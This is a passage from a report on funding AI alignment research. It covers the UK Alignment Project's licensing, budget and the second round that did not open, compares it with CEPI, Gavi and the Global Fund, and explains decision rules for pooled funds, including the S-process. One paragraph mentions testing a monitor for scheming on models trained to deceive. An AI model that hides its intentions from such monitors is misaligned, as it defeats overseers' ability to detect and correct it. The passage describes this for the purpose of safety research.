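The researcher's side keeps the intellectual property rights over any invention, code or data that the grant produces. In return, the Alignment Project gets a licence to use the work anywhere in the world without paying. The licence is non-exclusive, so the university can still sell the invention to someone else. It is also "sub-licensable", so the project can let others use the work. On that wording, AISI could in principle let a backer such as OpenAI or Anthropic use a method that a university developed with a grant, though it has not said whether it intends to. This might be good for alignment research, since a safety method helps only if the companies building AI adopt it, but a university hoping to license the method to those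 companies would see it differently.

The rules on publishing are less definite than a researcher might like. At the webinar, people asked twice whether funders had to approve publications, and one worried about having "multiple funders in the background". AISI answered that it would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, and that applicants should check with the funder before sharing their results. AISI could not easily make open release the default, as the AISF had, because its coalition included venture investors, who might want to keep a startup's discoveries secret.

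Companies also had to comply with British subsidy law, which limits how much public support a business can receive under a simplified procedure. A firm that had already received more than £315,000 of such support over three financial years could be ineligible. A company could instead take venture capital in exchange for part of its ownership. A startup might benefit from this, but unlike a grant, venture capital comes from an investor who wants the company to grow and eventually make money.

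If a project fails without good reason, the funders can stop paying or ask for part of the money back. The sponsor, who helped write the proposal, usually monitors the project through a monthly call with the team, so the funder learns about problems quickly. These calls take up a lot of AISI's time, since 60 projects would mean 60 calls a month.

### From £15 million to £27 million

The programme began with just over £15m. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by the UK government on 30 July 2025, describes three kinds of support: grants, up to £5m of cloud computing credits from AWS, and venture capital from private investors. The government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join by offering any of the three.

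By November AISI had more good proposals than it could fund. Irving wrote that about 100 applications were "very promising" and that the programme was £13m to £17m short. If he meant the shortfall for funding all of them, they would cost £28m to £32m in total, or around £300,000 per project.

In February 2026, AISI announced another £12m, bringing the total to £27m. OpenAI provided £5.6m ($7.5m), nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. The remaining £6.4m came from the other new partners (Microsoft, the Australian institute, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy) and possibly the original backers. The government mentioned Microsoft's support in its headline but did not give the amount.

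OpenAI and AWS are the only two of the 16 backers whose contributions have a figure in the announcements, and the AWS figure is a maximum:

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m | Grant |
| AWS | Up to £5m | Cloud computing credits |
| The other 14 backers | At least £16.4m, if the total includes AWS's credits | Not broken down |

Even AISI's own share is missing, so it is impossible to tell whether taxpayers or private donors paid for most of the programme.

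The split between cash, credits and investment is also unclear. The government did not say whether AWS's £5m was part of the original £15m. If the £27m includes the full £5m of credits, at most £22m was left for grants and venture investments, but if the credits were extra, the whole £27m could be cash. AISI told applicants that it had a computing budget with "AWS and other providers", and by August 2026 its website also mentioned credits for using AI models through an API, which lets other software call a company's model. One of the AI companies may have provided those credits, but AISI has not said which.

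There is no figure for venture capital. By February 2026 the government listed the three kinds of support as grants, computing and mentoring from AISI's scientists, and no longer included venture capital, although AISI still offered it on the project's website in August. The three projects AISI chose to describe are all at universities or a nonprofit. Perhaps few companies applied, or perhaps the investors are making their own decisions more slowly.

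The £27m total does not quite match the number of projects funded. By Irving's estimate, it should have nearly covered all of the promising proposals, but AISI funded only 60. If the whole amount went to those projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, 50% more than his estimate implies. The panel may have rejected some proposals on their merits, and the successful ones may have cost more than average. Some of the £27m may also have been credits or venture capital, which could not pay a team of economists' salaries. All three explanations could be true, and it is hard to say how much each one mattered without a list of grants by amount and funder.

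### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 AISI and the government promised another round for the summer. In March AISI wrote on its page of *priority research areas* that applications would probably reopen in summer 2026. But by August the project's home page listed applications as closed, and AISI wrote there that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

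AISI did not give a reason. One likely factor is that many of the people who ran the first round had left or were about to leave. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter of 15 June 2026, reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a group working on the theory of how AI models learn, to start a nonprofit called Sequent. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the project's backers.) Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution, is the organisation for which Coefficient Giving approved $160m. Its founders include Irving, as well as Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team, and more of the team's researchers are joining them. The founders describe the alignment team as the people who "ran the £30m Alignment Project". They probably rounded up AISI's own figure, which is slightly lower.

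The first round depended heavily on that team. Its members read over 800 applications, and the programme needed sponsors to help rewrite 101 proposals and then follow 60 projects. A replacement team could do the same work, but not within a few months of the old one leaving, and it would have to look after the 60 existing projects from the start.

The money may also have run out. In February the government called the £27m "available", which could have meant that some of it was for later rounds. But OpenAI described its contribution as money for the "current round", and by August AISI had said that it awarded over £27m to over 60 projects in the first round. If that used up the money, a second round of the same size would have needed another £27m, none of which the backers had publicly promised. In aligned funding, each partner makes a new funding decision for every round, so AISI could not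 simply use leftover money for the next one.

The staff departures and the lack of money are both on record, and either would have been enough to delay a round for a year, though there could also be another cause, such as a change of priorities within government. If the main problem was staff, AISI could start again once it had rebuilt the team, but if it was money, AISI would have to persuade its partners again without the people who persuaded them before.

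Researchers who were counting on the second round have some alternatives. AISI's future academic grants may look like its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project through a similar two-stage process, according to AISI's *Grants* page. That is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum. Resolution's founders say they may explore passing on money to other organisations, but for now they plan to concentrate on their own research. AISI had told the unsuccessful applicants of 2025, including the 41 teams that had already spent weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor, that they could revise and resubmit in a later round.

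## What do CEPI and the global health funds show about coalition funding?

The Alignment Project paid for one round of research and then stopped taking applications. Coalitions in global health have lasted longer, and governments and foundations have paid into some of them for more than twenty years. The one most like a research fund is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics.

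CEPI grew out of the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Scientists had already made promising Ebola vaccines and tested them in animals, but no company wanted to pay for large human trials of a product that few customers could afford. The founding partners were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the British health charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. CEPI's concept note (2016) described an interim board that also had members from industry and non-governmental organisations. The coalition launched in January 2017 with $460m of the $1bn it wanted for its first five years.

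CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) define it as an independent nonprofit association in Norway and allow it to pay only for vaccines and similar products "for which there is market failure or no commercial market exists". This restriction is meant to keep CEPI from subsidising vaccines that companies would develop anyway.

### Who controls the money

CEPI began with the World Bank as trustee. The Bank held donors' contributions in a trust fund and transferred money to CEPI when the work required it. CEPI chose the projects and signed the contracts, and the Bank had no say in which vaccines to support. Governments that already dealt with the Bank could therefore contribute without first having to trust a new coalition to hold their money. The institution that holds CEPI's money can still attend board meetings but cannot vote.

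CEPI's board has 12 voting members. Donors elect four of them, three for governments and international organisations and one for foundations. The board itself elects the other eight, who are independent and sit as individuals. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority of those attending. If everyone attends, the eight independent members can outvote the four elected by donors on any question decided by simple majority, including which vaccines to fund.

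The investors have more protection on decisions that could change the organisation. Borrowing, a merger or a closure needs nine of the 12 votes, so the independents need the support of at least one investor. The donors also meet separately as the Investors Council, which must approve any single investment above $100m before the board makes the final decision. At the annual members' meeting, each donor on the council has one vote, however much it has paid. The United States, which pledged $150m in 2022, has the same vote there as Singapore, which pledged $15m that year.

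Donors also have influence outside formal votes. Under the council's terms of reference, its meetings do not replace direct talks between CEPI and each donor, and donors have their own contribution agreements (CEPI, 2022). A government that pays a tenth of the budget can presumably meet the chief executive whenever it wants. But in the only record of council business from those years that CEPI summarised for its board, donors acted more like shareholders than programme managers. In March 2023, they wanted a public overview of the portfolio, clear criteria for deals made outside open calls, and an answer on whether CEPI should plan less work if it raised less money (CEPI, 2023).

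Below the board, the size of an investment determines who approves it. Under terms of reference that CEPI (2026) adopted in March, an executive and investment committee can approve investments of up to $50m, or another limit that the board sets. The committee can also admit new donors to the Investors Council.

CEPI's staff make most of its project decisions. Its *Portfolio Strategy & Management Board Terms of reference* (2025) describes a group that meets monthly, approves the scope of calls for proposals, picks projects and decides which to end. Nine of the group's 13 core members work for CEPI or advise its chief executive, and the other four are outside experts. If the members cannot agree, the chair, CEPI's deputy chief executive, decides. The chief executive makes the final decision within the authority delegated by CEPI's board.

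CEPI also has a scientific advisory committee, which advises on which diseases to prioritise and which developers to fund but cannot direct the staff or the board. Three of the portfolio group's four outside members also sit on this committee, so its members hear about a project well before it fails or succeeds. In a small field, it is hard to find experts who are independent of the organisations that get the money. For example, the committee's chair in 2016, Mark Feinberg, came from the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI), a nonprofit vaccine developer that CEPI now funds.

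The staff's power to stop projects depends on vaccine development happening in stages. A candidate goes through animal tests and then three phases of human trials. The first phase checks safety in a few dozen people, the second studies dose and immune response in hundreds, and the third usually tests in thousands whether the vaccine prevents disease. CEPI holds a "stage gate review" at set points in this process. A technical committee looks at the results and recommends whether to continue, and the portfolio group approves the recommendation or ends the project.

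CEPI can therefore hold back most of the money until there is evidence. A developer might get $5m for animal tests and the first human trial, with another $40m available only if the vaccine proves safe and produces enough antibodies. Early failures cost little, and CEPI can start funding several candidates against one disease without committing to the full cost of any.

CEPI's rules also set out how it can be dissolved. Two-thirds of the members must vote for dissolution, including a majority of the investors and a majority of the independent members. The members must then agree unanimously on which charities with similar purposes receive the remaining assets. The AISF's funders had published no such plan when its administrator closed.

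### What the coalition has produced

CEPI's best-known work came early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 23 January 2020, a week before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, CEPI announced support for three vaccines, from Moderna, the University of Queensland and Inovio, a small American company. Moderna received about $1m to make the first doses for human tests. Its trial began on 16 March, less than eight weeks after the announcement.

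Of the three vaccines, Moderna's went to hundreds of millions of people. The Queensland team and its partner abandoned theirs in December 2020 because a protein fragment in it caused some volunteers to test falsely positive for HIV. Inovio's never won approval in the United States. One success in three would be a good result for most vaccine portfolios.

CEPI went on to back 14 Covid-19 vaccines, with up to $388m going to the American company Novavax. The WHO cleared at least three of them for emergency use: Moderna's, Novavax's, and Oxford University and AstraZeneca's. It is less clear how much of this would have happened without CEPI. The US government put almost $1bn into developing Moderna's vaccine, roughly a thousand times CEPI's early grant, and would probably have paid for the first batch if CEPI had not. The strongest argument for CEPI's impact is that it moved before the large public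 funders had set up their own programmes.

CEPI's record on the neglected diseases it was founded for is more modest. Its first targets included Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah virus, none of which has a licensed vaccine yet. CEPI helped pay for a vaccine from the French company Valneva that in November 2023 became the first chikungunya vaccine approved in the United States. American regulators suspended its licence in August 2025 after reports of serious side effects.

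A 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tested the model again. Scientists have known about the virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire strain of Ebola, since 2007, but there is no licensed vaccine. CEPI offered more than $60m for three candidates when the country had 282 confirmed cases, according to Forbes Croatia's *Norveški CEPI jednoj američkoj kompaniji daje 50 milijuna dolara za razvoj cjepiva*. Moderna could receive up to $50m, and Oxford and IAVI shared $11.8m. By 13 September, the outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

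CEPI responded early in the outbreak, but its funding could not make up for the time lost in the years before. Its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, expected the first candidates to enter human trials within months, and Moderna's grant still had to cover animal tests. Feinberg, now IAVI's chief executive, also pointed out that nobody had clearly taken responsibility for organising and paying for the large trials. The WHO and American health agencies did much of that work in the West African epidemic, but in 2026 nobody could count on them to do it again. CEPI covers only part of vaccine development and depends on other institutions for the rest.

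### The dispute over access

Since public and charitable money was paying for the vaccines, the donors had to decide what companies owed in return. CEPI's first access policy, written in 2017, set detailed terms on prices, data sharing and the ownership of inventions. It also gave CEPI "step-in rights". If a company could not or would not carry on with a vaccine, it had to hand over the information, know-how and materials so that CEPI could take the project to another developer.

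Large vaccine companies objected, and they worried most about patents they had held before CEPI funded them. Modern vaccine makers often use one technology for many products, so a firm that let CEPI pass its methods to a competitor for a Lassa vaccine might endanger products worth far more. The Lassa vaccine had little commercial value, so the firm lost almost nothing by not taking part.

In December 2018 CEPI's board adopted a much shorter policy. The policy still aimed to get vaccines first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, whether or not they can pay, but it left most terms, including price, to be negotiated with each developer.

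Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, led the criticism and asked the board to reverse the change. MSF argued that CEPI had given up its firm commitments under pressure from industry. Published rules on prices and data bind every company and let outsiders check whether CEPI enforces them. When the terms are set in confidential contracts instead, each company can negotiate them away and outsiders can't check enforcement. MSF also objected that taxpayers and charities were carrying much of the cost and risk without a guarantee that poor countries could afford the result.

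CEPI replied that its goal had not changed and that the old policy had been unworkable. If the companies with factories and experience refused to sign, there would be no vaccine to provide access to. Separate contracts could also set different obligations for a university with no factory and a multinational. And CEPI could still write into the agreements the right to move a project to another developer.

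The two sides disagreed mainly about whether CEPI had enough bargaining power to keep the strict terms and still find capable partners. If it did, the revision gave up those terms unnecessarily, but if the companies would have walked away, the strict policy would not have protected access in practice.

Experience during Covid-19 supports each side to some extent. Moderna took CEPI's money in January 2020, but the international scheme for sharing vaccines, COVAX, had no supply agreement with the company until May 2021, by which time rich countries had bought most of the early doses. CEPI's grant of about $1m gave it little influence over a company with much larger backers. The contracts worked better with more money behind them. In June 2020, CEPI and Gavi, the international vaccine fund, signed a $750m agreement with AstraZeneca for 300 million doses, and the company promised not to profit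 during the pandemic. Even so, COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022, partly because India, the source of much of its supply, restricted exports.

An independent review, to which CEPI (2021) published a response, considered CEPI's access terms sound but could not yet test their effect in practice. Devex reported that a further review recommended including people from civil society and from low- and middle-income countries in CEPI's governance (Ravelo, 2022). CEPI was adding members to its Equitable Access Committee at the time, but its board reserves four seats for investors and none for the countries where the epidemics happen.

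AI safety funds also have to decide who may use the research they pay for. CEPI's experience suggests that a fund should settle these terms while companies still want its money. This is harder when the fund's grants are small compared with a company's own budget.

### Targets and pledges

CEPI raises money in five-year cycles, and its targets have been well above what donors first offered. The organisers of the March 2022 London summit, which opened the second cycle, wanted $3.5bn. *Steps Taken, a Leap Required*, an advocacy statement on the summit, counted $1.54bn from 13 countries and two philanthropic donors. Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* listed Canada and Saudi Arabia among the missing donors; they had previously given $88.8m and $150m respectively. Canada said it was still considering the request, so the eventual total may have been higher than the summit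 figure.

CEPI lowered its request for 2027 to 2031 to at least $2.5bn (Ravelo, 2026, *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*). That is $1bn less than it sought for the previous five years, although prices have risen since. In September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced $240m from Ethiopia, Norway and Britain. Norway promised $106m, close to its $111m in 2022, and Britain promised up to $134m. Those two sums add up to $240m, so Ethiopia's contribution was small or had no figure yet.

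| Fund and period | Target | Pledged | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI, first five years | $1bn | $460m at launch, January 2017 | 46% |
| CEPI, 2022–2026 | $3.5bn | $1.54bn at the March 2022 summit | 44% |
| CEPI, 2027–2031 | At least $2.5bn | $240m from three countries, September 2026 | At most 10% |
| Gavi, 2026–2030 | $11.9bn | Over $9bn at the June 2025 summit | About 76% |
| Global Fund, eighth round | $18bn | $11.34bn at the November 2025 event | 63% |

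These percentages need some caution, because a fund that expects to fall short has a reason to ask for more, and summit totals include only what donors have pledged by that day. CEPI's September pledges come from one announcement and may not include everything it has raised for the new cycle.

CEPI gives its donors an independent review before asking them for more money. Halfway through the 2022–2026 cycle, it commissioned one from the consultancies Itad and Market Access Africa, and CEPI (2025) published it with management's response about a year before the new appeal. It did much the same in its first cycle.

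### Gavi and the Global Fund after the American cuts

Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Both are much larger than CEPI and give votes to more kinds of people.

Gavi's board has 18 seats for institutions and groups with a stake in its work, nine for independent individuals and one for its chief executive, who does not vote. The 18 include donor governments, governments that receive vaccines, the Gates Foundation, UN agencies and vaccine manufacturers, so companies that sell to Gavi help govern it. These 18 members hold two-thirds of the votes, whereas at CEPI independent members hold two-thirds.

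The Global Fund splits its 20 votes evenly between two groups. One is donors, including private foundations and companies, and the other is recipient countries, charities and people affected by the diseases the fund targets. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, or seven votes from each if everyone attends, so either group can block a proposal that the other wants.

In 2025 the United States cut its support for both funds. The Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* recounts that at Gavi's summit in June, the Trump administration confirmed it would end US funding, while Britain and Norway reduced their pledges. The previous administration had promised at least $1.58bn over five years, which would have covered about half of the shortfall. A record number of donors pledged, as Gavi (2025) stressed, but the larger number did not make up for losing one of the biggest.

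Besides wanting to save money, the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., objected to Gavi's approach to vaccine safety. In a video message to the summit, he accused Gavi of neglecting safety and said the United States would give nothing more until it had regained public trust. He criticised a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough that Gavi supplies in poor countries. Gavi defended the vaccine and did not change its policy to keep American funding. The next month, its board had to cut the planned budget from $11.9bn to about $10bn. In July 2026, Gavi's *Resource mobilisation update* (2026) kept $11.9bn as the ambition, and its staff were still turning earlier pledges into binding agreements.

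The Global Fund did better with the same government. Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* reports an unexpected American pledge of $4.6bn, down from $6bn in the previous round. Other leading donors also gave less. The American share of the pledges was about 41 per cent, above the 33 per cent of total funding that Devex attributes to the United States. The fund therefore depended on its largest donor more than before, even though that donor had cut its pledge by almost a quarter.

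Pledges can also fail to arrive. In the middle of 2025, before the new round, the Global Fund told countries to take $1.43bn out of grants it had already agreed, because it was not confident that donors would pay everything they had promised. Clinics had to revise budgets in the middle of a three-year programme. (Economists have also studied whether the Global Fund's grants replace what governments would have spent on health themselves.)

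The voting systems made little difference to any of this. A board can decide how to spend the money it has, but it cannot oblige a donor to give again. Gavi's broad board may have made it easier to refuse Kennedy's demands, because one government could not rewrite its vaccine policy from inside, but the refusal lost Gavi the whole American contribution. In a fund with many donors, the others can cover part of such a loss. AI safety is more exposed, since Coefficient Giving alone provides most of the field's philanthropic money, a larger share than the United States holds in either health fund. OpenAI provides a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, which would still be hard to replace at short notice.

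### How far the comparison holds for alignment

CEPI's staff can stop a project because people in the field agree on what counts as progress. If a vaccine produces no antibodies in phase 2 trials, the developer, the funder and the regulator can all see that it has failed. Alignment research has no accepted series of phases, and nobody can yet test the final product. That product would be an AI system that is more capable than today's and reliably does what people intend.

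A portfolio manager at CEPI can compare the antibody levels of three Lassa vaccines, but there is no common scale for comparing the Alignment Project's grants for memory design, more predictable training and hypothesis checking. Each team can report that it has met its milestones, which the monthly payments depend on, but a team can finish every task on its plan without bringing safe AI any closer. The funder can tell whether a project is on schedule but may not know whether to double its budget.

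Some safety research resembles vaccine development. Apollo Research's monitor for scheming, which the AISF funded, could be tested in stages, first on recorded examples, then on models deliberately trained to deceive, and finally on agents doing real work. To pass each stage, it would need to reach a minimum detection rate and stay within a maximum number of false alarms. A fund could start six monitors, drop four after the first test and put most of its money into the other two. But a monitor that works on this year's models might fail on next year's, much as flu vaccines need updating. Results from the last stage would also be hard to confirm, because a model that hides its intentions well leaves few known cases to test against.

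Vaccine development for neglected diseases is also less orderly than the trial phases suggest. A third-phase trial needs people who are likely to catch the disease, and between outbreaks there may be almost none. CEPI therefore often pays to bring a candidate through the early phases and then keeps it ready. Like funders of alignment research, CEPI works with partial evidence, but its early trials measure something that experts believe matters. Alignment researchers disagree even about which early results matter.

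CEPI exists because few companies would develop a Lassa vaccine on their own, but AI developers already employ safety researchers and have commercial reasons to make models that follow instructions. The neglected research is narrower and harder to define. It includes theory with no near-term use, work that might embarrass a company, and results that would help every developer equally. An AI safety fund with CEPI's mandate would have to debate, project by project, whether companies would have paid for the work anyway.

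The best-known proposals for international AI research have mostly followed other models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, suggested an "AI Safety Project" similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It argued that safety research needs more people, computing power and access to advanced AI models than most outside researchers have, and that a large joint project could provide them. It also warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the systems, and that companies or governments might not trust it with their most valuable AI models. The paper mentioned Gavi and the Global Fund as models for a separate partnership to spread the benefits of AI. In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI similarly proposed a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training.

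A laboratory like CERN does its own research in one place, while CEPI funds research by others and can stop funding them. Since nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, there is a good case for CEPI's method of making many small grants and adding money later. It would let a fund support a theorist in Toronto and a company in London without asking either to move. But the method's advantage comes from reviews at which weak projects lose their funding, and alignment researchers agree least about this step. A fund that copied CEPI's boards and councils without these reviews would gain little.

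How much governance a fund needs also depends on its size. CEPI's donors review single investments only above $100m, and the whole Alignment Project, at about $36m, is below the $50m limit for CEPI's executive committee. CEPI plans to spend $2.5bn, so it makes sense for it to have twelve board members, an investors' council and a monthly portfolio group. For a fund of the Alignment Project's size, the cheaper parts to copy are a holder for the money that has no say over grants, a written rule for what happens if the fund closes, and an outside review before the next appeal to donors.

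## Who sets the priorities when several funders pay?

A fund's decision rule is the procedure that turns its funders' separate wishes into a single list of projects. CEPI's board is one of several ways to do this. The rule determines who can start a project, who can block one, and what a donor can do when it disagrees. The invented £10m fund, with £5m from a foundation, £3m from an AI company and £2m from a government agency, is small enough to try each rule on.

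### Votes, vetoes and boards

Some international bodies give members votes in proportion to the money they contribute. Under this rule, the foundation in the invented fund would have 50 per cent of the votes, the company 30 and the agency 20. If a project needed more than half the votes, the foundation could block any project, and could approve one with the support of either partner.

The voting threshold matters as much as each funder's share of the votes. If a project needed 75 per cent to pass, the foundation and the company could approve it together, and no project could pass without both of them. The agency would have a seat for its £2m, but its votes would never change a result. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16 per cent, so it can block them alone.

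With equal votes, any two of the three partners could start a project, so the company and the agency could spend the foundation's money on something it opposed. The foundation might respond by putting in only £2m and spending the other £3m itself. Equal votes therefore suit funders who pay similar amounts. If every decision had to be unanimous, each partner could block any project, so the company could stop every test of its own model.

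Under a third rule, the voters form blocs and a project needs a majority in each, as at the Global Fund. An AI safety fund could put developers in one bloc and everyone else in the other. The developers could then block research that might embarrass them, and the others could block research that mainly helped the developers' products. In the invented fund, the company would be the only member of its bloc, so it could veto any project while contributing 30 per cent of the money. If the bloc had four or five rival companies, one company would find it harder to stop a test of its own model, because its competitors might want to see the result.

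When independent members hold a majority on the board, as at CEPI, the donors cannot start or block an ordinary project by themselves, even if they all agree. These decisions then depend heavily on who the independent members are. The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026), a small American pooled fund for youth-led work on technology, added four seats to its steering committee for young leaders from organisations it had already supported, and gave each of them $75,000. The fund says this helped narrow its focus to AI, climate activism and mental health. So the new members influenced its priorities as well as its choice of grants, although people who have received a fund's money are not fully independent of it.

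Under all these rules, a donor that loses a vote can do little except argue, vote against the next project, or refuse to contribute to the next round. Money it has already paid in normally stays in the fund.

### One lead, or a shared list

Funders can also hand the decisions to a programme lead, who writes the agenda and has sole authority to start projects within an agreed budget. A donor that dislikes a project has to persuade the lead, or persuade the other donors to replace the lead.

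Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which has some of these features, is a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis runs the call with another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, and expects to give about $10m, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2m. Two named people drafted the text, and six outside advisers are attached to it. Astralis expects to make final decisions within eight weeks of an application, much faster than the AISF's open calls. A partner in such an arrangement has the most influence before the call opens, because the text largely determines which proposals come in.

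At the other extreme, funders can choose separately from a shared list, as they do in the Audacious Project, a group of wealthy donors hosted by the conference organisation TED. According to AP's *TED’s Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026), 35 donor families, each of which had to be willing to give at least $10m, met in California in October 2025 and committed $1.03bn to more than a dozen nonprofits. The project had spent more than a year choosing the nonprofits and helping them improve their plans, but the donors decided how much to give to each only when they met.

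No donor can block a project under this rule, because a single willing donor is enough. A donor that disagrees gives its money to something else. But the people who draw up the list have a lot of power, because a project that isn't on it gets nothing. Tiko, a nonprofit that runs health services for teenage girls in Africa, succeeded only on its third application. Many donors give more than they planned, partly because of what others in the room commit.

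### How earmarking gives control back to donors

Earmarking can override any of these rules because it settles part of the decision before anyone votes. Suppose the panel of the invented fund wants to spend £4m on interpretability, £3m on testing and £3m on theory, but the company and the agency both earmark their money for interpretability. Neither restriction would matter alone, but together they commit £5m to interpretability. The panel has to take £1m from testing or theory, even though the foundation's half of the money came without conditions.

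The United Nations has struggled with this problem for decades. In 2019, member governments promised to raise the untied share of funding for the UN's development work from about a fifth to 30 per cent by 2023, but they missed the target. They had agreed that untied money was better for the system as a whole, but each had reasons to keep control of its own contribution. For example, ministers can show voters a vaccination campaign more easily than a contribution to general funds.

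Donors to the World Health Organization influence its priorities by restricting how their money is used. In the early 2020s, members' compulsory dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and most of the rest was voluntary money tied to particular programmes or places. Each member had one vote on the budget, but the vote did not decide which parts received money. Polio eradication, which donors liked, was usually well funded, while work on conditions such as heart disease and diabetes was often short of money. In 2022 the members agreed to raise their dues in stages towards half of the core budget by about 2030, so that more of the spending would follow their joint decisions.

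The World Bank used a compromise in the trust fund for rebuilding Afghanistan that it set up in 2002 and managed for many donors. Each donor could state a preference for how up to half of its yearly contribution was used, and the rest had to be free of conditions. Governments could therefore point to projects they had backed, and the fund still had enough flexible money for less popular things, such as civil servants' salaries. A similar cap would suit an AI safety fund whose corporate members have strong views about topics. In the invented fund, a cap of one half would limit the company and the agency together to £2.5m of earmarked money, well below the £4m that the panel wanted to spend on interpretability.

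Earmarking does the least harm when applicants can seek other funding at the same time. For example, Ought, a research nonprofit, sponsors a themed fund on Lightcone Commons, a shared grant platform. According to the platform's *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, proposals also enter its standard round, so other donors can still support a project that Ought does not want to fund.

### The S-process

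The platform grew out of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn donates. SFF uses an unusual decision rule, the "S-process", which Tallinn devised with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funders use software to see how different choices would change the grants. Several people each direct part of the money to projects on a shared list, without voting on them.

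The funders first agree on a group of evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. In the 2021 rounds, Tallinn picked suitable candidates and made the final selection partly at random. The evaluators then read the applications and work through four steps:

1. Each evaluator states, for every applicant, how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use before a further dollar did no good, and how quickly the value falls in between. The result is a curve for each applicant.
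2. The software lets the evaluators take turns. At each turn, an evaluator gives a small amount, $1,000 in the 2021 rounds, to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on that evaluator's curves. Money that others have already given counts, so an applicant's value falls as its funding grows.
3. The evaluators meet several times to discuss applicants they disagree about, and change their curves. The software recalculates the grants each time.
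4. The funder states similar curves for the evaluators themselves, which decide how much money passes through each person. The funder can then change the final amounts.

An invented case shows how the steps work. Asha and Ben each direct £2m. They have three applicants: a lab that tests AI models, a group of theorists, and a training course for new researchers. To keep the arithmetic simple, each curve is a straight line from the value of the first pound down to zero. (If the first pound is worth 8 and the applicant can use £2m, the next pound is worth 4 once the applicant has £1m.)

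| Applicant | Asha: value of first pound | Asha: value reaches zero at | Ben: value of first pound | Ben: value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 8 | £2m | 3 | £1m |
| Theory group | 2 | £1m | 9 | £1.5m |
| Training course | 5 | £2.5m | 6 | £3m |

Asha starts with the lab and Ben with the theorists. Once each has given £500,000, the next pound for the theorists is worth 6 to Ben, the same as the first pound for the course. From then on he divides his money so that the next pound is worth the same to him in either place. The value he puts on each extra pound falls more slowly for the course, so he gives it £3 for every £1 he gives to the theorists.

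Asha carries on with the lab until each of them has given £900,000. The lab's next pound is then worth 4.4 to her. Because Ben has already put £300,000 into the course, its next pound is also worth 4.4 to her, so she starts to divide her money too. When both have spent their £2m, the grants look like this:

| Applicant | From Asha | From Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | £1.5m | £0 | £1.5m |
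| Theory group | £0 | £1m | £1m |
| Training course | £0.5m | £1m | £1.5m |

The software never compares Asha's numbers with Ben's, so Ben cannot get more for the theorists by doubling all his scores. Only his ranking of one use of money against another matters. If the software averaged the two evaluators' scores instead, all three applicants would score 5.5 for the first pound, and the £4m fund would give the course £1.9m, the lab £1.15m and the theorists £950,000. The course would gain £400,000 because neither evaluator dislikes it.

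Asha and Ben then discuss the result. If Ben persuaded Asha that the first pound for the theorists was worth 4 instead of 2, no grant would change, because his money would still bring the theorists close to £1m, the point at which she sees no value in further funding. The software therefore points evaluators towards disagreements that could affect the grants.

Finally, the funder might trust Asha more and move £500,000 from Ben's budget to hers. If each still gave in equal steps until the money ran out, the theorists would lose about £180,000, while the course would gain about £120,000 and the lab about £60,000.

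### How SFF has used it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) totals have grown quickly, and in every main round since late 2022 they have exceeded the estimate SFF gave beforehand. The figures come from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Round | Estimate | Total expected or paid |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | $8m | $10m |
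| First half of 2023 | $10m | $21m |
| Second half of 2023 | $9m–$21m | $21.3m |
| 2024 | $5m–$15m | $19.9m |
| 2025 | $10m–$20m | $34.9m |

The second 2023 figure includes $9.6m from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with different evaluators. About $9.7m of the 2025 recommendations depended on recipients raising money elsewhere, so some of it may never be paid out. SFF's rounds since 2019 total about $146m, which is consistent with the roughly $150m for more than 300 projects reported in Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). For 2026, SFF estimated $20m to $40m, including three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

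The 2025 round shows how much control the funder keeps. SFF had six evaluators on a main track and three each on tracks for "freedom" (avoiding concentrations of authority) and "fairness" (using AI to help people with little power). It expected the freedom evaluators to direct $2m to $4m, but they directed $14m, nearly as much as the main track's six. Tallinn's own curves help decide how much each evaluator directs, so the difference probably reflects his confidence in those three people more than a new interest in their theme. Applications that asked to be considered only on the freedom track received just $1.1m.

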